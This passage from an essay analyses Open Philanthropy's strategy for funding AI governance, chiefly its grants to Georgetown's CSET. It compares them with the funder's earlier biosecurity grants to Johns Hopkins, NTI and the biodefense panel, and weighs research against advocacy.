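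He cautioned that the opinions in the list were his own and not Open Philanthropy's, that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them could prove harmful on balance even if he was right about the overall situation. Research funding, for instance, could widen the gap between AI capabilities and safety methods if the government did not specify carefully what it was paying for. He thought the United States generally regulated too much, but he made an exception for AI because, as he put it, half of the experts on the technology saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

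He did not say in the post how he had overcome the uncertainty of 2020. He said that he was not explaining much of his reasoning, and he did not return to his earlier worry that Western regulation might favour less careful states. Research may have persuaded him that these policies were more likely to help than he had thought. But he might also have come to favour them without learning anything about whether they would help or harm, because he thought the stakes were higher or that there was less time. For example, if the possible benefit and harm of the third grant in the table were each 1,000 units instead of 100, the grant would be just as likely to backfire, but its expected benefit would be 100 units, and each of those units would cost $10,000 instead of $100,000.

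*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, written in 2025 by Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, quotes Muehlhauser's examples of sign uncertainty and explains that Open Philanthropy responded in the early years by supporting academic research, setting up institutions to investigate possible policies, and training people. The funder gave grantees a good deal of freedom, and as a result funded many who disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, which Berger and Oehlsen regarded as a strength. By 2025 they had firmer opinions of their own, including that democracies should keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. Their examples of valuable work included proposals to require large developers to adopt particular safety and security practices.

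Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called the early investments in the field "very prescient in hindsight". Open Philanthropy deserves credit for taking advanced AI seriously years before most philanthropists and governments did. But even if it was right about the technology, the institutions it funded could still have given bad advice about it.

### Whether capacity is neutral

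The strategy assumes that a funder can safely build capacity before it knows which policies are good. That assumption does not hold for a think tank, which has to decide what to study, whom to hire and what to recommend from its first year. CSET was publishing papers more than a year before Muehlhauser explained that his employer had no concrete list of goals.

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser named CSET's studies of semiconductor supply chains "and related policy options" among the research since 2015 that he had found most informative. This is good evidence that the centre helped its funder think, which was one purpose of building capacity. The studies may also have influenced the ideas about chips on his 2023 list, although he did not say so. But by publishing policy options for controlling the supply of chips, CSET was already pursuing an intermediate goal,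 which might either allow more time for caution or speed up a race.

Sign uncertainty therefore applies to institutions as well as to policies. Credibility gives an institution's advice more influence, whether the advice is good or bad. Suppose a new think tank has a 20% chance of becoming influential, and that its influence would have a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.2 × (70 − 30) = 8 units. If excellent hiring and good contacts double its chance of influence, the expected benefit doubles to 16. But if its influence has only a 40% chance of being good, the expected result is 0.2 × (40 − 60) = −4 units, and the same hiring and contacts make it −8.

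A defender of the strategy could argue that informing officials is safe even if lobbying them is not, since governments that understand AI should make fewer mistakes. A reader made a similar argument in the comments on Muehlhauser's 2021 post, proposing as a goal that the people with influence over AI be well equipped to make good decisions. Muehlhauser replied that there was no consensus even about making government "generically smarter about AI policy", although some of the doubters thought it would make little difference rather than do harm. The reader then conceded that officials also need good incentives and room to act. A ministry with the fixation on superiority that Danzig described might use better information only to pursue superiority more effectively.

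The better defence is that institutions can change course. CSET's staff could learn that a recommendation was wrong and withdraw it, while Congress might take decades to repeal a bad law. Open Philanthropy could also stop funding the centre. Both advantages are real but limited. A think tank that has built its reputation on a set of recommendations has reasons to stand by them, and its former staff take its outlook with them into government. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CSET twice in 2021, so it must have been broadly satisfied, but Muehlhauser does not explain in his account of 2020 how it judged whether the centre's influence was good.

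Funding people who disagree does not solve the problem by itself either. If grantees with similar influence disagree, their mistakes may partly cancel out, and officials hear several arguments. But CSET's first grant was more than 100 times the size of the one for Danzig's outreach. A funder can give grants to people with a wide range of opinions and still support some opinions much more than others.

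In 2019, even specialists disagreed about which direction to push policy, so building capacity was probably still safer than lobbying for a particular law. But its success depended on the judgement of the people Open Philanthropy chose and on the audience they served, and uncertainty about policy was not in itself a reason to expect it to succeed.

### Research or advocacy

Other critics thought the funders had been too hesitant. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety legislation, made this case in seven posts in 2025. In his summary of them, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate and called the ratio backwards. He argued that good ideas need advocates to become law, and that most governance research was too abstract to be much help in a political fight. He granted that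 a new field needs some abstract research, but thought this work was largely complete. Although his argument does not depend on it, Green-Lowe had a stake in the answer, since the first of his posts was partly an appeal for money for his organisation, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund.

This argument rests on two points missing from the funder's calculation. First, the value of a policy paper depends on whether anybody takes it to the people who can act on it. A tenth study adds little if nobody has taken the first nine to Congress. Second, a funder that waits until it is confident whether a policy would do good or harm may miss the chance to get it adopted, because legislation usually takes years and companies keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

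Berger and Oehlsen, giving the funder's side, said there were few obvious things to advocate in the early years. In 2025 they still saw substantial uncertainty and disagreement among experts about which policies would help, so they preferred to test different approaches and revise them. They were typically sceptical of regulation that would not reduce the worst risks, and wanted to keep support for safety bipartisan, which a badly judged campaign could endanger. American tax law is also an obstacle to funding lobbying, because it treats donations to lobbying groups less favourably than donations to ordinary charities.

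The reply is convincing for 2019 but less so for 2023, when the head of the governance programme could name 12 policies that he thought would help. Later events do not settle the argument. Berger reported that policymakers were less receptive to AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and cited the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model. Someone who favours research can take this as a sign that more lobbying would have been wasted, while Green-Lowe's side can argue that safety advocates lost because they had too little money and too few people.

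The criticism that the funder's institutions took positions too early strengthens the criticism that its advocates started too late, though the two seem to conflict. If building a think tank can itself do harm, then it was never the safe alternative to advocacy, and the difference in risk between them is smaller than Open Philanthropy supposed. Although a bad bill that passes binds everyone, advocacy for a specific bill has the advantage that anyone can read the bill and object to it. Outsiders find it much harder to judge the outlook of an institution with dozens of staff.

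Research and advocacy also overlap more than a ratio of three to one suggests. Carter wrote a study, briefed two senators on it and then drafted a law with their aides. CSET's analysts were not campaigning for a bill, but their many contacts among policymakers put them closer to decisions than an academic researcher would be.

The funder has since expanded its AI work. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Those categories do not separate out advocacy, so the growth is not evidence of a concession to Green-Lowe. A clearer sign of change came in July, when Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced the first appointment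 to that post. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank the funder supported early on, and now oversees both the funder's US AI policy work and its relations with government.

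## Health security as an earlier model

By the time Open Philanthropy paid for CSET's launch, it had spent nearly four years funding health security experts to work on another possible catastrophe, a pandemic worse than any in modern history. Health security treats epidemics and biological attacks as threats to national and international security. The field had developed around anthrax, influenza and hospital readiness, while Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in diseases that could threaten civilisation. As it later did with CSET, Open Philanthropy relied on institutions whose concerns were more ordinary than its own.

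### Grants to an established field

In April 2015 Good Ventures made a small first grant of $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a bipartisan group chaired by Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, a former Secretary of Homeland Security. The panel was short of money and had taken all its early funding from the biodefense industry. Open Philanthropy expected to disagree slightly with the panel about priorities. The panel wanted to protect the United States, whereas Open Philanthropy took a global view and worried more about diseases that could cause a pandemic than about anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. It supported the grant anyway because it thought the panel's advice would improve on existing policy.

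When it renewed its support in 2016, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that American biodefense goals were "not perfectly aligned" with its own but said they overlapped substantially. It also had some evidence of the panel's influence on legislation. A House defense bill and a separate Senate bill both contained language reflecting two of the panel's three main recommendations, which were to create a White House biodefense council and a national biodefense strategy.

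The largest sums went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank founded in 1998. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for a $16 million grant: hardly anyone in biosecurity had recently worked on global catastrophic risks, and the field had little independent policy research of any kind. The centre was funded largely by government grants and contracts, and Open Philanthropy hoped private money would let it give franker advice. The funder also valued the centre's record of training people who went on to work in the US government.

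The centre planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on catastrophic risks and the rest on general preparedness. Open Philanthropy accepted this split, although it believed the centre gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. It reasoned that the same systems for detecting outbreaks, distributing medicines and mobilising doctors would help in both cases, and that stopping an epidemic early is an important way to prevent a global disaster.

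The third grantee was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Sam Nunn, of the Nunn–Lugar Act, and the media owner Ted Turner had founded in 2001. Open Philanthropy had particular confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, the new head of NTI's biosecurity programme, who had been responsible for global health security and biodefense on the National Security Council staff. It did not expect NTI to focus on catastrophe as much as Open Philanthropy did, and predicted only a "moderate level of engagement" with the idea.

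| Date | Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Biodefense panel | $300,000 | Meetings and first report |
| August 2016 | Biodefense panel | $1,800,000 | General support, including $500,000 added in February 2017 |
| October 2016 | Johns Hopkins | $2,744,000 | Fellowships for future leaders in biosecurity |
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins | $16,000,000 | General support and work on catastrophic risks |
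| October 2017 | NTI | $6,000,000 | Biosecurity programme |
| January 2018 | Biodefense panel | $2,588,162 | General support |
| November 2018 | NTI | $1,900,000 | Work on catastrophic biological risks |
| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins | $20,192,755 | Renewal |
| February 2020 | NTI | $8,000,000 | Renewal |
| February 2020 | Biodefense panel | $2,970,000 | General support, under the panel's new name, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense |

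The seven awards that came before CSET total about $31 million, a little over half of CSET's first grant. So Open Philanthropy gave one new AI think tank more than it had given three experienced biosecurity groups combined.

The later grants suggest that the funder's concerns became more prominent. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had hoped that NTI would do some work relevant to catastrophe, but in 2020 it listed reducing global catastrophic biological risks first among the purposes of its funding. NTI may have changed its priorities, or the funder may simply have become more explicit about its own. Jaime Yassif, the programme officer who had recommended the 2017 grant, also moved from Open Philanthropy to NTI to run the projects that the $1.9 million paid for, as NTI announced in *NTI Receives Grant to Further Efforts to Counter Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*.

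### From anthrax to the end of civilisation

Health security was already a compromise between doctors and security officials. In the early 1990s American security and law-enforcement agencies saw bioterrorism as their responsibility, and doctors had little involvement. D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins centre to change that. The centre ran a simulated smallpox attack, Dark Winter, for national-security experts and officials. Then, in the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations, killing five people and infecting 17 others. One biosecurity expert told Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, for *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019), that he had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff before the attacks of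 11 September, and that members of Congress began calling him the day after.

These threats were still small by the funder's standards. Zabel (2017), who worked on biosecurity for Open Philanthropy, told effective altruists that discussing events with more than a million deaths had been "kind of taboo" in the field until very recently. Money was scarce, and researchers could more easily show that their work was relevant if they studied smaller, more frequent attacks and outbreaks. Open Philanthropy was concerned with events that would kill or severely harm a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 influenza pandemic had. It guessed that the most likely cause was a deliberate attack with an engineered pathogen.

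In 2017 staff at the Johns Hopkins centre introduced the term "global catastrophic biological risks" for such events. Their definition, which *For the Good of the Globe* quotes, covers biological events that could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not control even by acting together. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not mention extinction or future generations, so a public-health official could accept it without having a view on the far future.

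Others used the term for disasters of different severity. Watson (2018) explained in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* that the Johns Hopkins centre used the 1918 pandemic, which killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, as a rough lower limit. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) at NTI came closer to the funder's meaning in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, defining the risks as events that might endanger civilisation's long-term survival.

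Experts outside this small circle did not immediately embrace the idea. In 2017, Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed 44 specialists from 11 countries and found no shared understanding of it. Most thought of the Black Death or the 1918 influenza, while some included malaria and HIV because they kill millions over time. One set the threshold for an existential event at 5 billion deaths. Several found the term awkward, and the researchers warned that it could alienate poorer countries because it usually excluded the diseases those countries already had.

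They advised advocates to say "pandemic" instead, avoid the most extreme scenarios, present the problem as solvable and point out that preparing for a catastrophe also helps with everyday disease. The advice drew partly on the history of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet. In 1983, Carl Sagan and his colleagues published calculations that assumed a war of 5,000 megatons, and other scientists thought that choosing such an extreme case was manipulative.

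A minority of interviewees saw a danger in this approach. One compared it to preparing for a rainy day in Florida when the real threat was a hurricane, and feared that if advocates made catastrophe sound routine, it would never get the planning it needed. Zabel expected the largest biological risks to look "pretty different" from familiar ones, because someone would have engineered the pathogen to be destructive. She called it an open question how much work on small risks would help with large ones. Open Philanthropy's case for letting Johns Hopkins spend two-thirds of its time on general preparedness depended on how much that work would help with the largest risks.

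### Clade X

The centre presented the new idea to Washington on 15 May 2018 with Clade X, a day-long simulation funded by Open Philanthropy. Ten people played US government leaders in a series of National Security Council meetings. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X*, they included former senator Jim Talent as defence secretary, a former CIA general counsel as the agency's director, and Julie Gerberding in her old job as head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Tom Daschle, who had received one of the anthrax letters and sat on the biodefense panel, played the Senate majority leader. The centre's director, Tom Inglesby, played the national security adviser.

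The scenario began with a new respiratory disease in Germany and Venezuela. The players learned that it was a parainfluenza virus carrying genetic elements of Nipah, a much deadlier virus, and that a fringe group that wanted to shrink the human population had created and released it. Its designers made the virus only moderately contagious and moderately lethal. There was no vaccine, and by the end 150 million people had died, 15 million of them in the United States. (Accounts of how long this took range from a year to 20 months.)

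The centre then presented six goals for the United States, which it listed in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X Pandemic Exercise Highlights Policies Needed* (2018):

1. Become able to produce vaccines and drugs for a new pathogen within months.
2. Develop a strong and lasting system for global health security.
3. Build a national public health system that can cope with a pandemic.
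4. Plan how to use all of the country's healthcare resources in a catastrophe.
5. Adopt an international strategy for research that makes pandemics more likely.
6. Prepare the national-security community to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

Someone who had never thought about human extinction could support nearly all of this. Even the scenario's death toll, 150 million, was moderate by Open Philanthropy's standards. That was about 2% of the world's population in 2018, a smaller share than the 1918 influenza killed, so it fell short of the threshold that Zabel had described. Watson presented Clade X to effective altruists as a catastrophic-risk exercise, but when someone in the audience asked about the 150 million deaths, she replied that humanity had recovered from pandemics on that scale before. The scenario came closer to the funder's worst case only in a projection, reported by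 Business Insider, that the virus could have killed 900 million people if attempts to make a vaccine had kept failing.

Nearly 150 people attended Clade X, including staff from the White House and the defence and intelligence agencies, according to HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*. The centre later briefed congressional staff, and members of Congress played a version of the scenario. Watson said there were signs that Clade X was influencing a bill in the House. The exercise's effect on preparedness is much harder to see. COVID-19 arrived less than two years after the exercise and caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but neither the warning nor the pandemic drew lasting attention. Matheny, by then head of RAND, said in an interview for *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* that policymakers were "sick and tired of hearing about the pandemic and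 having to pay for it".

### The same pattern in AI

In AI policy, Open Philanthropy again funded a centre at a respected university. The Johns Hopkins centre belongs to the university's school of public health and CSET to Georgetown's school of foreign service, and officials already hired from and listened to both universities. But the Johns Hopkins centre was almost 20 years old when the large grants began and had its own habits and reputation, whereas CSET's founders could design a new centre.

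The funder also looked for a leader whom officials trusted. Cameron came to NTI from the White House staff, and Matheny came to CSET from the intelligence community. Matheny also links the two fields because he once worked at the Center for Biosecurity, as the Johns Hopkins centre was called for part of its time at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Staff moved from the funder to both organisations, Yassif to NTI and Toner to CSET.

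Both cases used mainstream terms, "pandemic" for a threat to civilisation and "national security implications" for whatever AI might do. But biosecurity specialists studied how to translate their concerns into everyday language, published their advice and told readers which larger risk "pandemic" stood for. CSET's launch announcement included no such explanation.

Finally, catastrophic risk was one of several subjects the grants covered. The biosecurity grants were considerably clearer about its share, because the Johns Hopkins centre had agreed to spend about a third of its resources on catastrophic risks, and anyone could later check whether it had. Open Philanthropy specified no comparable share in its three goals for CSET.

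None of this proves that the funder copied its approach from biosecurity to AI, so it is safer to call biosecurity a parallel. The funder did not describe its biosecurity grants as a template for AI when it explained them, and when Zabel compared the two subjects in 2017, she mostly described how they differed. The same people may have learned from biosecurity, but a foundation that likes established experts and general support would probably have made similar grants in both fields anyway.

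### Where the parallel fails

Health security was an established policy field when Open Philanthropy began funding it. Governments had agreed in 1972 to give up biological weapons, and the anthrax letters had shown Americans what an attack could look like. Congress had passed major biodefense laws in 2004 and 2006, and the government was spending heavily. A new funder could add a neglected topic to a field that already had officials, budgets and recognized main threats. AI policy had little of this in 2019, so CSET's analysts would help to decide what officials regarded as the problem. This gave the funder a chance of much greater influence, but it also made a mistake in framing more serious.

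Pathogens are also closer to being a common threat. An epidemic that starts in one country can kill people in all the others, so governments have a selfish reason to help each other stop it. Even so, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty, and Iraq built one too. Watson thought that some countries were still working on such weapons. But these governments had to hide their work, and no American politician campaigns for leadership in biological weapons.

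Many people campaign for leadership in AI. Zabel said the best outcome in biosecurity is "just nothing", whereas AI that develops well could do an enormous amount of good. She added that defences in biology are less closely tied to the source of the danger. A country can develop a vaccine on its own without making the disease more dangerous, although some of the same techniques could help an attacker. In AI, the companies and armed forces that might make a system safe are often the ones building it.

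Security language has a different effect in AI policy than in health policy. An official who accepts that a pandemic threatens the nation will ask for vaccines, hospitals and better disease surveillance. If China responds by developing vaccines faster, Americans are no worse off and may be safer. An official who accepts that AI is vital to national security may well ask for safer AI, but the more obvious request is to build more AI sooner. If China does the same, each country has a reason to speed up.

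The advice to stress everyday benefits applies poorly to AI for the same reason. Pandemic preparedness reduces everyday disease, but for a defence ministry, the everyday benefits of understanding AI are better intelligence analysis and more capable weapons. Pointing these out to win the ministry's attention makes the technology more attractive to it.

### Warning the wrong people

Biosecurity specialists had long worried that a warning could reach people who would use it to cause harm. *Open Philanthropy Project Update on Biosecurity* (Zabel 2018) uses the term "information hazard" for this, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom's related idea of the "unilateralist's curse" explains why good intentions are not enough. If many people independently decide whether to publish something dangerous,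 it will be published if even one of them wrongly judges it safe. Suppose 20 researchers hold the same harmful finding and each has a 5% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Zabel chose to defer to more cautious colleagues. She thought there was minimal risk in sharing one document with someone she trusted, but she was withholding it because an adviser disagreed. She also said that too much secrecy makes recruitment harder and leaves people unable to judge which problems matter most. An audience member asked Watson whether broadcasting Clade X live could spread dangerous information. She replied that her colleagues always kept the risk in mind and tried not to give anyone "a recipe". They could describe the consequences of an engineered virus in detail without giving instructions for making one.

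Public-health critics had a different objection, that preparing for an attack could create danger. As Schoch-Spana and colleagues recount, the physician Victor Sidel feared that some biodefense measures would make adversaries suspect an offensive programme or provoke them into developing new weapons. Henderson rejected the idea that preparing for biological attacks meant condoning them, and worked to overcome doctors' moral reluctance to take part. This was a good answer to colleagues who thought the work improper, but it did not address Sidel's concern about how a rival government would interpret the preparations.

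Both worries are harder to answer for AI policy. A biosecurity expert who warns officials about terrorists can leave out the technical details that terrorists would need. With AI, the officials themselves may want the capability described, and withholding the technical details would not stop them from pursuing it.

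## The case for funding security institutions over openly risk-focused ones

When CSET opened, several organisations already worked openly on catastrophic risks from AI, and Open Philanthropy funded them too. But its first grant to CSET was more than twice the total of its main awards to three of the best known from 2015 to 2019. Open Philanthropy did not set out a full argument for preferring a security institution. Readers can reconstruct one from its statements and those of CSET's founders, but must infer some of the most important steps.

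### The alternatives in 2019

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford University that focused on what Open Philanthropy (2017) called "strategic analysis of existential risks". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, did mathematical research on how to keep very capable AI systems under control. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) combined research with public outreach, and organised a 2015 conference that persuaded some prominent scientists to take AI safety more seriously.

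| Organisation | Main awards from Open Philanthropy, 2015–2019 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | $1,995,425 (2017); up to £13,428,434 (2018), of which $12,250,810 was firm by January 2021 | $14.2 million |
| MIRI | $500,000 (2016); $3,750,000 (2017); $2,652,500 (2019) | $6.9 million |
| FLI | $1,186,000 (2015); $100,000 (2016); $100,000 (2017); $250,000 (2018); $100,000 (2019) | $1.7 million |

These sums total about $23 million, including some money to FHI for biosecurity. The funder kept supporting such groups after it began funding CSET, and gave MIRI another $7.7 million in 2020.

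None of the three was well placed to advise American security officials. FHI was in another country and belonged to a philosophy faculty. The 2018 award was the faculty's largest ever donation, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Part of the money paid for FHI's Governance of AI programme, which did study policy. Allan Dafoe, who led the programme, told effective altruists in 2017 that superhuman AI would probably arrive within several decades and might threaten humanity's existence, and that research on "AI grand strategy" was urgently needed. Toner, at CSET, thought that pursuing a grand AI strategy through the US government would be "kind of dicey". She described the Oxford group as more global and more interested in the bigger picture.

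MIRI had trouble convincing even its funder. Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant despite "strong reservations" about the research. It found the quality hard to judge and worried that a larger sum would look like an endorsement. A very positive review by an outstanding machine-learning researcher helped change its mind about the size of the grant in 2017, although its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. A Pentagon official without such technical advisers would have had much less basis for judging the research. In any case, Open Philanthropy listed research, workshops, a summer programme and internships as the activities for the 2019 grant, but no policy advice.

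FLI was better at getting attention, but it used campaign methods. In 2016 it planned to urge universities and cities not to invest in companies that produced new nuclear weapons systems. Open Philanthropy doubted that this would change nuclear policy much. The campaign would also have made it awkward for FLI to approach a defence department that was buying those systems.

Despite the weaknesses of these three groups, Open Philanthropy had an alternative to a centre that talked mainly about national security. It could have paid former officials to start a Washington think tank on catastrophic risks from AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had done something similar in biology, with trusted experts who named the largest risks and spent most of their time on ordinary ones. An AI centre that copied this approach might have struggled to get a hearing, because AI lacked biosecurity's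 long history of real attacks and epidemics. But this was the most serious alternative to CSET, and Open Philanthropy did not discuss it when it explained the grant.

### What the funder looked for

Open Philanthropy discussed at length whether officials would trust Matheny. It spoke to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking and concluded that people in those circles respected him and found him credible. The conversations were effectively reference checks, so it kept them on background, and outsiders can't tell who vouched for him or whether anyone had doubts. Open Philanthropy also considered him "unusually attentive" to the risks of new technologies, and thought he combined this with government experience to a unique degree.

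It had similar reasons for liking his colleagues, who came from the CIA, the Pentagon and the military courts. It said they were well qualified to give "high-quality, safety-conscious advice", but did not specify what the advice should contain beyond "safety-conscious". In the biographies it published, the experience closest to its own concerns was Toner's work on AI policy and Michael Sulmeyer's on arms control and stability between the United States, Russia and China. None of the biographies mentioned technical research on AI safety. However, Matheny told Georgetown University that the team included people who had worked on strategy at DeepMind and on policy and ethics at OpenAI.

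Open Philanthropy called the grant "an excellent bet" and the best chance it expected for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of. It also listed what could go wrong:

- Advanced AI was so poorly understood that it might be too early for anyone to give policymakers useful advice.
- CSET might attract attention to AI and so bring on harmful regulation, although the funder believed that the centre shared its caution and would communicate carefully.
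- The case depended substantially on Matheny. If he left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.
- Any new organisation would meet difficulties that nobody had foreseen.

The funder might have preferred a discreet institution partly because it feared harmful regulation. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that people paid to think about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. He thought publicity had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage and could turn AI researchers against any discussion of the risks. He wanted "thoughtful, credible, public analysis" of whether governments should intervene, even if the answer for the foreseeable future was no.

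### How the founders explained CSET

Matheny presented the centre as a response to policymakers' demand for analysis of AI, which he said had grown much faster than the supply over the previous four years. He recalled that as an official he had made high-stakes decisions about technology with less data than he wanted, because he was short of time or could not reach the right experts. In his launch-day statement, reproduced in CSET's *Georgetown Launches Think Tank on Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), he said new technologies would bring "profound benefits" but also "new risks", without saying how large the risks might be.

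When Georgetown's interviewer asked Matheny about press coverage of AI, he said that someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most current systems. He thought they were more likely to lead to "digital Flubber" (Flubber is the uncontrollable goo in a Disney comedy) than to Skynet. This did not contradict Karnofsky, whose worst fears were about future systems, but Matheny did not go on to discuss those fears. He asked how the United States and its allies could build sturdier systems, and how they could compete while cooperating on safety.

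Toner also emphasised demand. She told Wiblin and Harris that busy officials had great difficulty distinguishing good analysis of AI from "oversimplified cliches". Wiblin asked whether people at CSET or in Washington considered the possibility of machines that could reason generally and take on new tasks as humans do. A similar possibility had first led Open Philanthropy to fund AI work. Toner said that she did not consider it in her "day job", although it was interesting to read about at weekends. She said that people in Washington regarded the idea with "healthy skepticism", and that CSET wanted to inform decisions that were coming up soon.

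### The argument in five premises

Neither founder said that CSET would earn officials' trust now in order to warn them about catastrophe later. That is nevertheless the most natural way to connect the funder's purpose with the centre it paid for. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Government decisions will shape how advanced AI turns out. Open Philanthropy stated this.
2. In the United States, many of these decisions will fall to defence, intelligence and foreign-policy officials. Open Philanthropy stated part of this when it called them "key policymaking communities". Muehlhauser made the prediction outright in 2021, speaking for himself.
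3. Those officials trust people with credentials like their own and discount speculative risks. The reference checks imply the part about credentials. The rest is an inference.
4. A trusted institution will raise the larger risks when they become pressing. This is an inference.
5. The cost of saying less about those risks in the meantime is acceptable. This too is an inference.

The two premises about government alone give a reason to advise security officials, but not to do it through an institution that said little about catastrophe. The case for choosing such an institution depends on the claims about trust, later warnings and the drawbacks of waiting, for which the funder offered the least support.

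### Government decisions

Open Philanthropy expected more frequent demands for government action as AI improved, and thought that government spending and regulation could greatly change both the benefits and the risks. Matheny (2017) had told effective altruists much the same while he was still running IARPA. He said that governments both reduce and increase catastrophic risks, and that they alone make some decisions, such as whether to go to war, which weapons to field and how to build new technologies into critical systems. He added that even junior officials can affect enormous budgets; a 10% chance of influencing a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation.

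That figure measures how much money an official might influence, not how much good would come of it, so, as with the funder's grants, it is unclear whether the net effect would be good or bad. Wiblin raised a deeper doubt when he asked whether, if AI is like electricity, a group studying electricity and security in the late nineteenth century could have changed anything. Toner said she would need to read more history to answer.

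She had a better reply when he suggested that governments might do best to stay out of AI. Agencies were going to act anyway, for instance by regulating self-driving cars or restricting foreign students, and CSET could help them avoid mistakes. This argument applies even for people who want very little regulation. The premise that agencies will act also looks stronger now. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* calls the federal government probably the world's most consequential regulator of AI, because it has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and key parts of the chip supply chain.

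### Which officials decide

In his 2017 talk, Matheny described the agencies that deal with catastrophic risks, many of them security bodies. He singled out the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies problems that may be decades away, such as new weapons that could upset deterrence. He also described the command responsible for American nuclear weapons and the intelligence agencies that estimate how far foreign biological weapons programmes have advanced. If the danger is an arms race or an accidental war, these are the right agencies to advise.

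Security officials are less obviously the right people if the danger is a badly designed system at a private company. Matheny's own list also included civilian offices, among them the White House science and budget offices and the congressional committees that approve spending. One of CSET's earliest recommendations was that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, set up a national facility for testing AI products and try to write technical standards for safety and reliability. Toner thought institutions around the world would adopt such standards if someone could write them. So the premise is true, but it supports giving security officials a large share of the attention, not nearly all of it. It also concerns only one country, although the funder was worried about the whole world.

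### Trust and credentials

Toner's account of how to be taken seriously in Washington partly supports the claim about credentials. Her first, half-joking advice was to get older. She also recommended knowing the subject, and finding out what the other person wanted and helping them achieve it. Georgetown's name made it easier to get access to people in security because they already respected it.

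She was a partial exception. She was an Australian who had never worked for the US government, had recently spent nine months in Beijing and had been in Washington for about six months, yet a congressional commission had already invited her to testify. However, she had a Georgetown post and a former intelligence official as her director. Her experience suggests that an institution can lend its credentials to people who lack them, which is an argument for building one.

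There is also a practical reason to prefer insiders. Toner said that outsiders frustrate officials by announcing that "the Department of Defense should" do something without knowing how the department makes decisions. People who have worked there can propose a change that somebody has the authority to make.

It is less clear that officials discount risks simply for being speculative. Toner's remark about healthy scepticism suggests that they did when the risk was human-like AI. But the Office of Net Assessment exists to think decades ahead, and Matheny said that IARPA had led White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. It may be more accurate to say that officials ignore risks they cannot connect to any part of their job. If so, an adviser in 2019 could have raised the prospect of losing control of advanced AI by explaining what it would mean for, say, a programme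 to buy autonomous weapons. Credentials would still have helped, but the adviser would not have had to put off raising the subject.

### Raising the larger risks later

The best evidence that CSET would eventually speak up about catastrophic risk was the background of its director, Matheny, which made him unlikely to forget the issue. His earlier work at FHI had focused on existential risk, according to the biography printed with his *Government driven science and technology*. In 2017 he said he had gone into government because he thought researchers such as Nick Bostrom were cleverer than he was, and he could do more good by getting money to people like them.

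CSET was also freer to say unwelcome things than a think tank that depends on government contracts and has to worry about losing them. In Schneider's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, the interviewer recalled that Open Philanthropy had given the centre "a lot of latitude" in its early years, and Matheny agreed that early CSET had been less constrained than RAND, the much larger research organisation he went on to run.

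Toner thought that people who brought slightly different considerations into a discussion could change the result, though she did not expect the centre to steer the government through a detailed plan. Her example of such a change, which she admitted was grandiose, was the Cuban missile crisis. In Robert Caro's telling, Robert Kennedy influenced the decisions because he thought about the effects on civilians more than others in the room did.

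Kennedy, though, was already in the room and did not have to persuade anybody that the crisis was real. CSET would have to recognise that advanced AI was becoming dangerous and then warn people who had come to it for advice on something else. It was poorly suited to this because it chose many of its topics in response to policymakers' questions. Those policymakers were sceptical of general AI, so they were unlikely to ask about it until the danger was obvious to everyone. By then a warning from CSET would be worth much less.

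A trusted institution can try to change the question its clients ask. Matheny has said that when federal clients bring RAND a badly framed question, its researchers tell them so, and maybe a third of the time persuade them to accept a better one. That is a respectable rate for an organisation with a 75-year reputation, but it means that clients usually keep their original question.

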